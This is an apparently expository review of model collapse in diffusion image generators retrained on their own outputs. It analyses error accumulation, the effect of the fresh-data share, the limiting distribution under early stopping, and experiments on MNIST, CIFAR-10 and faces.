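The one-round divergence Iᵢ compares a new model only with the mixture it trained on. That mixture already contains the errors of earlier models, so the models can drift far from the real data over many generations even if every Iᵢ is small. *Quantifying Error Propagation* (Khelifa et al.) therefore tracks the accumulated divergence, Dᵢ = χ²(p̂ⁱ‖p_data), from one generation to the next.

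### How mixing shrinks old errors

Let rᵢ = p̂ⁱ/p_data − 1 be the current model's relative error at a given image. It is 0.5 where the model generates something 50% too often and −1 where the model generates nothing. Dᵢ is the average of rᵢ² over the real data. For the mixture,

qᵢ/p_data = α + (1 − α) p̂ⁱ/p_data,

qᵢ/p_data − 1 = (1 − α) rᵢ,

χ²(qᵢ‖p_data) = (1 − α)² Dᵢ.

The last line comes from squaring the one above it and averaging over the real data. At α = 0.1, an image that the model generates 50% too often is 45% too common in the training set, so its squared error falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The identity is exact because the same factor applies to every image, however large the error.

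Training then adds an error of its own. Let aᵢ = (p̂ⁱ⁺¹ − qᵢ)/p_data be the difference between the new model and its training mixture, relative to the real density. Then

rᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) rᵢ + aᵢ.

If the loop starts from the real distribution, repeating this step gives

r_N = a_{N−1} + (1 − α) a_{N−2} + (1 − α)² a_{N−3} + …

An error that is m rounds old therefore contributes directly to the current model with a weight of (1 − α)^m, or (1 − α)^(2m) when the error is squared. It can also contribute indirectly by changing the errors that later networks make, for example by leaving them too few pictures of some subject to learn from.

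Squaring the one-round equation and averaging over the real data gives the recursion for D:

Dᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)² Dᵢ + Aᵢ + 2(1 − α) cᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the average of aᵢ² and cᵢ is the average of rᵢaᵢ. The term cᵢ is positive if the new error tends to reinforce the old ones and negative if it tends to undo them. If the two are unrelated, cᵢ is zero, and D follows the same recursion as the squared error of a Gaussian's mean when each round replaces the old data.

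Aᵢ and Iᵢ both measure the new error of one round, but Aᵢ weights each image's contribution by qᵢ/p_data. While the model stays close to the real data, this ratio is near 1 and the two are almost equal. They differ where the model overproduces a feature. Suppose a watermark appears in 1 of 10,000 real photographs and 1 of 100 generated ones. At α = 0.1, the watermark is about 90 times as common in the mixture as in the real data. If it is 10% more common in the next model's images than in the mixture, this adds 0.00009 to Iᵢ but 0.008 to Aᵢ.

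### When every round adds some error

Suppose the score error energy never falls below some positive level ε², because the training sets stay the same size or because the network can't represent the score exactly. Khelifa and colleagues prove that D then can't vanish. Real data make up a share α of the mixture, so qᵢ/p_data is at least α everywhere and Aᵢ is at least αIᵢ. Their one-round theorem gives Iᵢ ≥ ηε²/8 for small errors, where η is now a lower limit on the observability coefficient in all rounds. Since (a + b)² ≥ a²/2 − b² for any two numbers, old errors can hide only part of a new one:

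Dᵢ₊₁ + (1 − α)² Dᵢ ≥ αηε²/16.

D therefore can't be very small in two consecutive rounds. In at least one of them it must reach

αηε² / (16(1 + (1 − α)²)).

The paper states this as a lower bound on the limit superior of D, the highest level that D keeps approaching or exceeding however long the loop runs. The proof also shows that the long-run average of D is at least this large. D can fall below this bound in a single round if the new error happens to cancel the inherited one.

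With ε² = 0.01 and η = 0.3, the guaranteed level is about 0.00001 at α = 0.1, 0.00008 at α = 0.5 and 0.00017 at α = 0.9. The bound falls with the fresh share because of the proof technique, even though old errors last longest when the fresh share is small. The inequality Aᵢ ≥ αIᵢ covers the worst case, in which all the new error lies where the current model generates nothing and only the fresh data put any weight. A model that is still close to the real data has few such regions. If the model generated everything at least half as often as it occurs in the real data, qᵢ/p_data would be at least 0.55 at α = 0.1, and the bound would be 5.5 times higher.

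The paper also proves that if the energies have no positive floor but add up to infinity, the divergences Dᵢ add up to infinity too. The main text wrongly concludes from this that Dᵢ can't converge to zero. If the energy in round i is 0.01/i, for example, the total grows without limit, but each round's error becomes negligible and Dᵢ can fall roughly in proportion to 1/i. The appendix has a weaker, correct version, in which Dᵢ can't both converge to zero and have a finite total. In the slides for a 2026 talk, Venkataramanan also states only that the total is infinite.

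The distinction affects how fast a developer's training sets would have to grow. If the energy falls in proportion to 1/n and the sets grow linearly, from 10,000 images to 20,000 and then 30,000, the energies sum to infinity. But in the Gaussian loop with a fixed fresh share, linear growth is enough for the squared error of the mean to approach zero, because each round's sampling error tends to zero and mixing in fresh data keeps shrinking the errors from earlier rounds.

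### The discounted sum

For energies with a finite total, Khelifa and colleagues prove that D stays bounded. They also relate it to a sum over past rounds:

D_{N+1} + C_bias ≍ Σ (1 − α)^(2(N−i)) εᵢ² + (1 − α)^(2(N+1−i₀)) D_{i₀}.

The sum runs from i₀, the round from which the assumptions hold, to N. C_bias is a constant, and ≍ means that each side is at most a fixed multiple of the other, although the inequalities in the appendix are slightly looser. The last term is what remains of the divergence at round i₀. In the sum, an error m rounds old has weight (1 − α)^(2m), because the loop has since mixed in fresh data m times.

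For example, suppose every round has an energy of 0.01. The sum then tends to

0.01 / (1 − (1 − α)²) = 0.01 / (α(2 − α)),

which is 0.053 at α = 0.1, 0.013 at α = 0.5 and 0.010 at α = 0.9. With a 10% fresh share, an error's weight halves about every 3.3 rounds. After ten rounds it is 12%, and after twenty it is 1.5%. With a 50% share, each round removes three quarters of the weight, and with 90% it removes 99%, so almost the whole sum comes from the latest round.

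This example illustrates the formula, but the theorem doesn't cover it because constant energies don't have a finite total. The sum also differs from D because only the observable part of the energy reaches the samples. With η = 0.3 and unrelated errors, D would settle at about 0.016, 0.004 and 0.003 for the three fresh shares.

With no fresh data (α = 0), every error keeps its full weight and the sum grows by 0.01 per round, reaching 0.2 after 20 rounds and 1 after 100. The theorem excludes this case, in which C_bias would be infinite because its formula divides by α².

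The total is hard to keep finite if each round replaces the old data. Again assuming that the energy falls in proportion to 1/n, the training sets must grow faster than linearly. Using 10,000 × i² images in round i would be fast enough, but round 100 would then need 100 million images, including 10 million fresh ones at α = 0.1. Even then, a network of fixed size might have some score error that no amount of data removes.

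The theorem also needs an assumption, A5, that the one-round bounds don't. A5 keeps overproduced images, such as those with the watermark, from dominating Aᵢ. It applies to the region where the model's relative error exceeds √(Dᵢ/ζ), for some ζ between 0 and 1, and limits how strongly the training mixture can overrepresent that region. By Chebyshev's inequality, the region contains at most a fraction ζ of the real data. With the paper's example value δ = 3, A5 limits the average cube of qᵢ/p_data over real data in the region, whereas a finite D limits only the average square.

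Khelifa and colleagues call this assumption mild and argue that some such condition is unavoidable. The assumption is hard to check for images, and it requires the same limit to hold in every round from i₀ onwards. A loop that keeps amplifying an artefact could exceed that limit. Venkataramanan lists these moment assumptions among the open questions, along with bounds for large score errors.

### Errors that point in the same direction

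The discounted sum adds squared errors, as if every cᵢ in the recursion were zero. The actual total depends on whether errors from different rounds reinforce or cancel. The table shows the value at which D settles, as a multiple of Aᵢ, for three simple patterns when Aᵢ is the same in every round.

| Fresh share α | Unrelated errors | Same error every round | Same error with alternating sign |
|---|---|---|---|
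| 0 | no limit | no limit | 0 and 1 in turn |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 0.83 |

For unrelated errors the multiple is 1/(α(2 − α)), as in the discounted sum. For an error that repeats exactly, it is 1/α², the square of the factor by which the Gaussian loop multiplies a constant bias. At α = 0.1, repeated errors therefore produce 19 times as much divergence as unrelated errors of the same size. With ε² = 0.01 and η = 0.3, D would settle at roughly 0.3 for repeated errors and 0.016 for unrelated ones. For a bell curve, the repeated error would move the mean by about 0.055 standard deviations in the same direction every round, for a total shift of 0.55.

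No lower bound of this kind can grow like 1/α as the fresh share α falls, because successive errors can alternate. When each new error cancels much of the previous one, D stays below Aᵢ however small α is. Fresh data then raise D slightly, because they remove part of the old error that the new one would have cancelled.

Errors from random sampling are roughly unrelated between rounds, since each round draws new images. Errors from the network's architecture or the training procedure are more likely to repeat, as in the network of Cui and colleagues, which loses variance every time it is retrained. Image models also show some evidence of repeated errors. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa and colleagues retrained a model on CIFAR-10 for eight generations and found that its pictures lost more and more fine detail, fastest at small α. They attribute the loss to smoothing by the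 learned sampler, which accumulates over the generations.

That paper also accounts correctly for the direction of errors. It tracks the averages of certain polynomials of the data, the simplest being the mean, and adds up the errors in each average with their signs. An error that repeats in every round grows to at most 1/α times its original size, which agrees with the table.

The proof of the discounted sum contains a mistake. It adds up the errors with weights of (1 − α)^m, then bounds the square of this total by the sum of the squared terms. For positive numbers the square of the total is the larger of the two, since (1 + 1)² is 4 but 1² + 1² is 2. A correct version weights the energies by (1 − α)^m instead of the smaller (1 − α)^(2m) and multiplies the whole sum by 1/α. For a constant energy of 0.01 at α = 0.1, the corrected sum is 1, compared with 0.053 in the original. An error's weight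 in the corrected sum halves every 6.6 rounds instead of every 3.3.

### The size of the constant

The theorem remains true despite this step, but only because C_bias is so large. The appendix defines it as the larger of two quantities. One of them is

D_max × (1 + 2(1 − α)²/(1 − (1 − α)²)),

where D_max is the uniform upper bound on D from an earlier step of the proof. C_bias is therefore at least as large as any value that D can take.

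C_bias is so large that both halves of the relation hold automatically. The upper half states that D is at most C_bias plus a multiple of the discounted sum, which is true for any D up to D_max, whatever the sum is. The lower half states that D + C_bias is at least αη/16 times the discounted sum, minus a term for the starting divergence. Under the theorem's conditions, the right side never exceeds 1/16, while C_bias is always above 12/α², or 1,200 at α = 0.1, so the inequality would hold even if D were zero in every round. Both halves would also hold if the formula gave the oldest errors the largest weight instead of the smallest.

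The explicit constants are very large. With δ = 3 and α = 0.1, D_max is more than five trillion, even if all the other constants take their most favourable values. The mean of a bell curve would have to shift by more than five standard deviations for the curve to diverge that much from the original. The proof is meant only to show that some finite bound exists, so this figure should not be read as a prediction.

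If a loop learns perfectly from some round onwards, the exact identity implies that D is multiplied by (1 − α)² each round, so at α = 0.1 only 1.5% of it is left after 20 rounds. But the paper's bound on the long-run level of D includes a positive constant that remains even when all the errors shrink to zero, so the theorem doesn't show that a loop with vanishing errors returns to the real distribution.

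The constant looks avoidable. Its largest part comes from images at which the new model and its training mixture differ by more than a chosen relative amount, ρ. The proof bounds these images' contribution to Iᵢ by a fixed number that grows as ρ shrinks. But the contribution can't exceed Iᵢ itself, which is small when the score error is small. Using Iᵢ as the bound instead would leave only a term for the rare regions that A5 controls. That term would also shrink toward zero if A5 held for smaller and smaller regions as the errors shrank.

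The requirement of a finite total also does less work than it appears to. The recursion behind D_max has the form

√Dᵢ₊₁ ≤ β√Dᵢ + constant + 2εᵢ,

with β below 1. The theorem already assumes that εᵢ² is at most 1, so this keeps D bounded even if the errors never fade. A loop with small constant errors, whose energies have an infinite total and whose D can't vanish, therefore also has a bounded D under the same assumptions, although the paper states boundedness only for energies with a finite total.

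In the abstract of the accepted version, Khelifa and colleagues write that in a certain regime the accumulated divergence "can be expressed as a discounted sum of score estimation errors". The theorem doesn't establish this for the level of D. The evidence for the discount is the exact equation for rᵢ₊₁, which shows how quickly the direct effect of an old error fades. To predict the level of D, a developer would also need to know how much of each score error is observable, how strongly the model overproduces rare images and how closely the errors of different rounds align.

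A stronger assumption gives an upper bound without an added constant. If no model in the loop ever generates anything more than B times as often as it occurs in reality, qᵢ/p_data is at most α + (1 − α)B, and the recursion gives

√Dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − α)√Dᵢ + √((α + (1 − α)B) Iᵢ).

With B = 2, α = 0.1 and a one-round divergence of 0.003, D can't settle above 0.57. D also goes to zero whenever Iᵢ does, even if the errors have an infinite sum. But the assumption of a bounded density ratio fails even for a Gaussian whose mean has shifted slightly, because the ratio grows without limit in one tail.

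The Wasserstein-2 distance avoids the problem of extreme density ratios. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa and colleagues use it to bound the distance to the limiting distribution, where a loop with early stopping but no other errors would settle. The bound discounts old errors and has no added constant, but errors fade more slowly than in the equation for rᵢ₊₁. Apart from the effect of early stopping, it multiplies an old error by √(1 − α) per round, which is about 0.95 at α = 0.1, compared with 0.9 in that equation. This is because mixing leaves 90% of the probability mass where the old model put it, so the average squared distance that mass must move falls by only 10%. Each error in the bound is the Wasserstein-2 distance between a round's actual and ideal output, and the paper leaves deriving these distances from the score error and the amount of training data to future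 work.

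## The distribution the loop converges to

A loop with a fixed fresh share can keep its errors bounded and still never reach the real distribution. In *Quantifying Error Propagation*, Khelifa and colleagues left open whether the loop converges to a particular distribution. Their June 2026 paper, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, answers this for a loop with a fixed stopping time. They first assume that early stopping is the only source of error.

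### Noise that builds up

Let U_t stand for the forward process run for a time t. A perfect sampler that stops at t₀ returns its training distribution with t₀ units of noising left in it, so

p̂ⁱ⁺¹ = U_t₀(α p_data + (1 − α) p̂ⁱ).

The leftover noise enters the next training set. A perfect learner reproduces it along with the pictures, and the sampler then adds more.

Two properties of U_t make this loop solvable. Adding noise to a mixture is the same as adding it to each part and then mixing, and running the process for a time s and then t is the same as running it for s + t. Real data that entered in the latest round have therefore gone through t₀ units of noising, data from the round before through 2t₀, and so on. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives the limiting distribution:

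p_∞ = α U_t₀ p_data + α(1 − α) U_2t₀ p_data + α(1 − α)² U_3t₀ p_data + …

The loop converges to a mixture of increasingly noisy copies of the real distribution. When the share of fresh data is α = 0.1, the copy noised for time t₀ has a weight of 10%, the copy noised for 2t₀ has 9%, and the copy noised for 3t₀ has 8.1%. The average noising time is t₀/α, which is 10t₀ at α = 0.1 and 2t₀ at α = 0.5.

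If the first model generates the real distribution, the first N terms match those of the limit after N rounds. The remaining weight, (1 − α)^N, is all on the copy with N doses of noise, whereas in the limit it is spread over noisier copies. At α = 0.1, the remaining weight is 12% after 20 rounds.

### Why there is only one limit

Suppose two loops have the same real data, fresh share and stopping time but different current models. We can pair up the images in their training sets, matching each real image with itself and the generated images in whatever way puts them closest together. Only a fraction 1 − α of the pairs are then any distance apart, so mixing multiplies the squared Wasserstein-2 distance by at most 1 − α. The forward process brings the two images in each pair closer by a factor of e^(−t₀/2), if both receive the same noise. One round therefore multiplies the distance between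 the two loops by at most

κ = √(1 − α) · e^(−t₀/2).

Because this contraction factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that retraining leaves exactly one distribution unchanged, and that repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. A poor first model therefore has no lasting effect. Bertrand and colleagues could guarantee convergence only when the first model was close to a good one, but they didn't assume perfect learning.

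Khelifa and colleagues state the theorem for data with a smooth, positive density and a score whose average squared size is finite. The pairing argument requires only that the data have a finite average squared length, so it also covers photographs that occupy a thin part of pixel space.

Real data don't guarantee a single limit in every kind of loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) applies the same fixed-point theorem to a loop in which people select the generated samples they like and those samples change what people like. It guarantees a unique limit only if the synthetic share is small enough to damp both kinds of feedback. When the models train only on selected synthetic samples, the loop has several possible limits, each consisting of a single repeated item.

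### What happens at extreme settings

As α approaches 1, the limit approaches the real distribution with noise added once. As t₀ approaches 0 at a fixed α, it approaches the real distribution. As α approaches 0 at a fixed t₀, it approaches a standard Gaussian, which for images means static. At every setting in between, the limit differs from the real distribution, unless the real data already follow a standard Gaussian.

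The last two limits have opposite effects. When α and t₀ are both small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio t₀/α, which is the average noising time. A loop with α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.001 converges to nearly the same distribution as one with α = 0.01 and t₀ = 0.0001.

Early stopping also changes how the pure loop collapses. A Gaussian refitted to its own samples loses its variance, and Borkar's loop ends with copies of a single image. With perfect learning and early stopping, the variance moves towards 1 in every direction. If the data have mean 0 and variance s² in some direction, the limit has variance

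c s² + (1 − c), with c = αe^(−t₀) / (1 − (1 − α)e^(−t₀)).

Photographs vary little in most directions, so the noise adds variance in those directions. If the data have a nonzero mean, the limit also gains some variance along the direction of the mean, because older copies have shrunk further towards zero than newer ones. Even if the data are Gaussian, the limit generally isn't, because it is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

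### Two peaks

Khelifa and colleagues illustrate the limit with data that form two equally common bell curves, centred at −a and a, each with standard deviation s. After a noising time t, the centres are at ±ae^(−t/2) and each curve has variance s²e^(−t) + 1 − e^(−t). Two equal bell curves form separate peaks only if each centre is more than one standard deviation from the midpoint, so both peaks survive as long as

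t < ln(1 + a² − s²).

For a = 2 and s = 0.5, the right side is about 1.56. With t₀ = 0.5, only the three newest copies meet the condition.

| Doses of noise | Centres | Standard deviation of each curve | Separate peaks? | Weight at α = 0.1 | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.56 | 0.74 | yes | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | ±1.21 | 0.85 | yes | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 3 | ±0.94 | 0.91 | barely | 0.081 | 0.125 |
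| 4 | ±0.74 | 0.95 | no | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 5 or more | closer to 0 | closer to 1 | no | 0.656 | 0.063 |

The copies with two peaks have a total weight of 0.27 at α = 0.1 and 0.875 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the sum of all the copies has a single peak at zero, where the real data are rare, while at α = 0.5 it still has two peaks. The fresh share can therefore determine whether two groups in the data stay distinct, even if every network in the loop is perfect.

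A stopping time of 0.5 is far larger than those used in practice. Khelifa and colleagues used t₀ = 0.001 when they retrained their CIFAR-10 model. With that value, the 1,558 newest copies keep both peaks, and at α = 0.1 the older copies have a combined weight below 10⁻⁷¹, so early stopping alone would never noticeably merge the peaks.

A little grain remains in the images. At t₀ = 0.001, one round leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.032 in each pixel value. In the limit, the standard deviation is 0.033 at α = 0.9, 0.045 at α = 0.5 and 0.1 at α = 0.1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, these correspond to about 4, 6 and 13 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

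*A PDE Perspective on Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) also derives a bound on the Wasserstein-2 gap from a single early stop, which scales with the square root of the stopping time t₀. For the loop's limit, the bound has t₀/α in place of t₀. At α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.001, it is therefore roughly the same as for a single round stopped at 0.01.

*Score-Based Generative Modeling with Critically-Damped Langevin Diffusion* (2021) notes that leftover noise can noticeably worsen FID even when it is hard to see, so its sampler runs to a cutoff and then takes one last step without adding new noise. This kind of step removes most of the leftover noise, but it also biases the variance downwards. It moves each noisy image towards the average of the clean images that could have produced it, and these averages vary less than the clean images do. For Gaussian data with variance 0.01 in some direction, an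 exact denoising step at t₀ = 0.001 removes about 9% of that variance. A loop that ended every round this way would lose variance where the loop described here gains it, and the formula for p_∞ wouldn't apply.

### The limit in Hermite polynomials

The mixture formula doesn't directly show which features of the data survive, so Khelifa and colleagues follow the averages of *Hermite polynomials*, a family that begins, after the constant 1, with x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. These average to zero over a standard Gaussian, so their averages over the data measure how the data differ from that Gaussian. The first measures the mean and the second the variance around zero. Higher ones reflect asymmetry, tails and separate peaks. For images, each polynomial is a product of such polynomials in separate pixel values, and its degree is the sum of their degrees. A polynomial of degree 100 might involve 100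 different pixel values, or just one, raised to powers as high as 100.

These polynomials are convenient because noising affects the average of each one separately. Running the forward process for time t multiplies the average of a degree-n polynomial by e^(−nt/2). For example, the average of x² becomes e^(−t) times its old value plus 1 − e^(−t), so the average of x² − 1 gets multiplied by e^(−t).

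Let H be the average of a degree-n polynomial over the real data and h its average over the limiting distribution. Another round must leave h unchanged, so

h = e^(−nt₀/2) [αH + (1 − α)h].

Solving for h gives h = mₙH, where

mₙ = αe^(−nt₀/2) / (1 − (1 − α)e^(−nt₀/2)).

The table shows how much of each average remains at t₀ = 0.001. The last column gives the effect of stopping early once, without retraining.

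| Degree | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | One early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Low-degree averages barely change at any of these fresh shares. The factor falls to one half at about degree 190 for α = 0.1 and degree 810 for α = 0.5. With 90% fresh data, retraining adds little to the effect of a single early stop.

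The whole limiting density can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials only if the real density, relative to a standard Gaussian, has a finite mean square. Data on a thin surface and data with heavy tails fail this condition. The formula for the average of a single Hermite polynomial holds whenever that average is finite. Pixel values are bounded, so the formula holds for images at every degree.

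### High degree doesn't mean fine detail

In their abstract, Khelifa and colleagues describe recursive training as "a low-pass filter". In image processing, a low-pass filter blurs a picture by removing fine detail. They warn in the main text that their filter acts on Hermite degree, not spatial frequency, although an appendix refers to "high-frequency modes".

The strength of a fine stripe pattern in a set of images is an average of squared pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values, so it involves only polynomials of degree 2 or less, however narrow the stripes are. In the limit, the pattern's strength is c times its strength in the data plus (1 − c) times its strength in static, with the same c as for the variance.

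Static is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas photographs are much weaker at high ones. Suppose a fine pattern is 1% as strong in the photographs as in static. With t₀ = 0.001, its strength in the limit nearly doubles at α = 0.1 and grows by about 20% at α = 0.5. A broad pattern 100 times as strong as static loses about 1% at α = 0.1. Early stopping therefore makes images grainier. When a retrained image model loses fine detail, as the one trained on CIFAR-10 did, there must be another cause, such as errors in the learned sampler.

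### Imperfect learning

Let δᵢ be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the actual output of round i and that of a perfect sampler with the same stopping time. Each round first multiplies the distance to p_∞ by at most κ and then adds at most δᵢ. After N rounds, the distance is therefore at most

κ^N × (starting distance) + δ_{N−1} + κδ_{N−2} + κ²δ_{N−3} + …

If no δᵢ exceeds δ, the model eventually stays within about δ/(1 − κ) of the limiting distribution. The table gives the figures for t₀ = 0.001.

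| Fresh share α | κ | Rounds to halve the starting distance | Largest multiple of δ | Multiple for a repeated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.948 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.316 | less than 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The last column shows that the bound isn't overly loose. The column describes a dataset with a single image and a sampler that moves every image by δ in the same direction each round. If we ignore the early-stopping noise, the generated images are eventually shifted by δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on, in proportions α, α(1 − α), α(1 − α)² and so on. The root-mean-square shift is δ√(2 − α)/α, or about 14δ at α = 0.1. Errors in different directions would add up to a smaller shift.

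The bound limits the distance to p_∞, which is some distance from the real distribution. At α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.001, the distance between p_∞ and the real distribution is at most about 0.1 per pixel value. A one-round error of just over 0.005 per pixel value makes the bound larger than that. With errors of that size, we can't conclude from the theorem whether the model ends up closer to p_∞ or to the real distribution. Early stopping alone would lead to p_∞, but at such a small stopping time the learning errors may matter more.

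The theorem also does not ensure that δᵢ stays below a fixed level. The error depends on the number of training images and on the mixture, which the loop keeps changing. If δᵢ tends to zero, the model converges to p_∞. Khelifa and colleagues state this result for errors with a finite sum, but their inequality also gives the more general result because κ reduces the influence of every old error.

The bound for each Hermite average is more detailed. Each round multiplies the existing error in a degree-n average by (1 − α)e^(−nt₀/2). Errors in high-degree averages fade faster because later rounds of noising blur these finer errors just as they blur the data. At α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.001, if every round adds an error of the same size, the total reaches at most ten times that size at degree 1, seven times at degree 100 and about twice at degree 1,000.

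### Stopping earlier and earlier

Even with more fresh data, p_∞ remains at least as far from the real data as a single early stop would leave it. A developer could instead reduce the stopping time from round to round. Khelifa and colleagues call this an annealed truncation schedule and prove that, with perfect learning and a fixed fresh share, the loop converges to the real distribution whenever the stopping times tend to zero. If they tend to a positive value, the loop converges to the same distribution as if it had used that value from the start.

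The stopping times don't need a finite sum. Each round adds a dose of noise, but it also replaces a share α of the data, so the average noising time A changes according to

A_{N+1} = (1 − α)A_N + t_N,

where t_N is the stopping time used to produce model N + 1. Suppose the stopping times are 0.5, 0.25, 0.167 and so on, falling like 1/N, with α = 0.1. The average noising time rises to 0.86 by round 5 and then falls, reaching 0.14 by round 50. With a constant stopping time of 0.5, it would be nearly 5 by then.

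Khelifa and colleagues ran this loop for 50 rounds on a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians. The KL divergence from the real distribution fell towards zero under this schedule, and faster when the stopping times decreased like 1/N². It levelled off when the stopping time stayed at 0.5 or decreased only to 0.2. They used the exact formulas instead of training networks, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether a developer could follow such a schedule.

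In the error-free theory, the bound for a finite number of rounds never gets worse when any stopping time gets smaller, so the best plan would be to use a tiny stopping time from the first round. Reducing it gradually makes sense only if later networks can learn the score at times closer to zero than earlier ones could, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

### How close to zero a network can learn

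For arbitrary data, the average squared length of the score is at most d/(1 − e^(−t)), the value for a dataset with a single image. This bound grows without limit as t approaches zero. The loop helps a little, because older synthetic data have been noised many times and so have a smaller score. But every round adds fresh data with no noise, and recent synthetic data have very little.

Learning the larger score takes more data. To balance the score error against the bias from stopping early, *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models* sets

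t₀ = n^(−2/(2β + d)),

where β, at most 2 in this theorem, measures the smoothness of the density. In ten dimensions with β = 2, halving t₀ requires 128 times as many samples. A stopping time that falls like 1/N would then need ten million times as many samples in round 10 as in round 1.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental this obstacle is. *From optimal score matching to optimal sampling* (2024) attributes early stopping in most theoretical work to score estimators that are suboptimal at small t, and argues that an optimal method should do without it. *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks* (Liu, Yang and Zhu, 2026) supports this view for sufficiently regular data. Its bounds on the score and its derivatives stay finite down to t = 0 within any fixed region, so a smaller stopping time increases the sampling error only by logarithmic factors. *Diffusion Models with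 Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026), however, finds early stopping optimal for heavy-tailed data. Continuing below the best stopping time with a different estimator reduces the bias only slightly and adds variance.

The favourable result probably doesn't apply to images. The approximation theorem that Liu and colleagues use requires the score to have about (d + 3)/2 derivatives, which is more than 1,500 for 32 by 32 colour images. It also requires the data to have a density. Photographs concentrated near a thin surface may not have one, and a finite set of training images doesn't.

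Khelifa and colleagues prove that the size of the score stays bounded under a shrinking schedule if the real distribution's score has a finite average squared length. For data without this property, they suggest two alternatives. One is to let the stopping time fall only to a small positive floor, which leaves a small permanent bias. The other is to reduce the fresh share along with the stopping time, so that α_N is at most a fixed multiple of t_N. This limits the fresh data's contribution to the bound, because the fresh data have the steepest score and make up an ever smaller part of the mixture.

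The second alternative, however, defeats the purpose of the schedule, because the average noising time depends on the ratio of stopping time to fresh share, and this ratio no longer falls to zero. If the fresh share is always ten times the stopping time and both fall like 1/N, the average noising time settles at 0.1 instead of zero. With finite training sets of constant size, a fresh share that falls to zero also lets the sampling error grow without limit in the Gaussian loop that discards old data.

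A positive floor is therefore more practical, but no formula gives its value for a real network. *Downsizing Diffusion Models for Cardinality Estimation* (2025), which uses a small diffusion model to predict how many rows a database query will return, chose the stopping time by trial and error. The search started at 1/1280 and doubled the value when the training error was too large. The best value increased with the dimension of the data. A developer who retrains an image model could repeat this search in every round. When the fresh share is small, halving the stopping time removes about as much noise from the limit as doubling the fresh share, provided the network can still learn the score.

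## Experiments that vary the real share and measure sample quality

Alemohammad and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of retraining loops for image generators. One loop trained each new model only on generated images, another added generated images to a fixed real dataset, and a third took in fresh real data every round. Their main generators were StyleGAN2, which trains against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, and a standard diffusion model with 500 denoising steps. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and the diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained every new model from scratch.

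### Biased sampling

Developers usually sample a generator in a way that favours typical, clean-looking images. They can do this in StyleGAN2 by keeping the random input close to its average, and in a diffusion model by using *guidance*. In guidance, the sampler predicts the noise with and without the class label, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This makes a requested 7 look more clearly like a 7 but reduces the variety of 7s. Alemohammad and colleagues put both techniques on a single scale, written here as τ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and smaller values mean a stronger preference for typical images.

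In the pure loop with τ = 1, precision and recall both fell from round to round. The generated digits started in ten clusters, one per digit, but the clusters drifted away from the real ones and merged, and by round ten the digits were illegible. With τ = 0.8 the digits stayed legible, but variety within each class shrank until the model produced little more than one version of each digit. FID rose in both cases. When the researchers kept all 60,000 real digits in the training set alongside 60,000 generated ones, the same problems appeared more slowly.

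### How much synthetic data the fresh-data loop tolerated

In the fresh-data loop, Alemohammad and colleagues trained the diffusion model each round on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones, a fresh share of 50%. They ran the loop twice, once starting from a model trained on 2,000 real digits and once from a model trained on 3,000. Both runs reached the same FID within a few rounds, as expected if the loop has a single limiting distribution.

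The paper's figures for how much synthetic data a loop can tolerate come from simulations of a 100-dimensional Gaussian. The simulations estimate how many real samples a model trained from scratch would need to match the loop's long-run accuracy. If this number exceeds the number of real samples per round, the synthetic data help. The paper did not vary the share of fresh data used to train the diffusion model.

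Synthetic data seemed to help in any amount when sampling was unbiased, but with biased sampling it helped only up to a threshold. This threshold stopped growing as the real dataset grew, so with ten times as much real data, the highest ratio of synthetic to real data that still helped could be much lower.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose that the sampler multiplies the model's variance by τ and that each round uses s synthetic samples per real one. The variance then settles at

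1 / (1 + (1 − τ)s)

of its true value, however large the training set. With 10% fresh data, s is 9, so τ = 0.97 removes 21% of the variance and τ = 0.9 removes 47%. For a large real dataset in d dimensions, this loss outweighs the benefit of the synthetic data once a round contains slightly more than d/(1 − τ)² synthetic samples. In 100 dimensions, this is about 1,200 samples at τ = 0.7 and 5,000 at τ = 0.85, whether the round contains ten thousand real samples or a million.

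The biased case is more realistic because most developers use some guidance or select the best pictures by hand. In the simulations, drawing the synthetic samples from many past models instead of only the latest one also improved accuracy, with diminishing returns.

### A fixed real dataset and short updates

Bertrand and colleagues varied the real share on photographs, but they reused the same real images in every round. They retrained three models on CIFAR-10: two diffusion models and a flow-matching model, which transforms noise into images along smooth paths. They also retrained one of the diffusion models, EDM, on 70,000 faces. Each round combined all the real images with up to an equal number of generated ones, so the real share ranged from 50% to 100%. Another run used only generated images.

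Every model diverged when it trained only on its own output. On CIFAR-10, EDM stayed stable at every nonzero real share. On faces, it stayed stable only when the real share was above about two thirds. That figure matches the theorem's threshold, but probably by coincidence, because EDM was stable well below the threshold on CIFAR-10.

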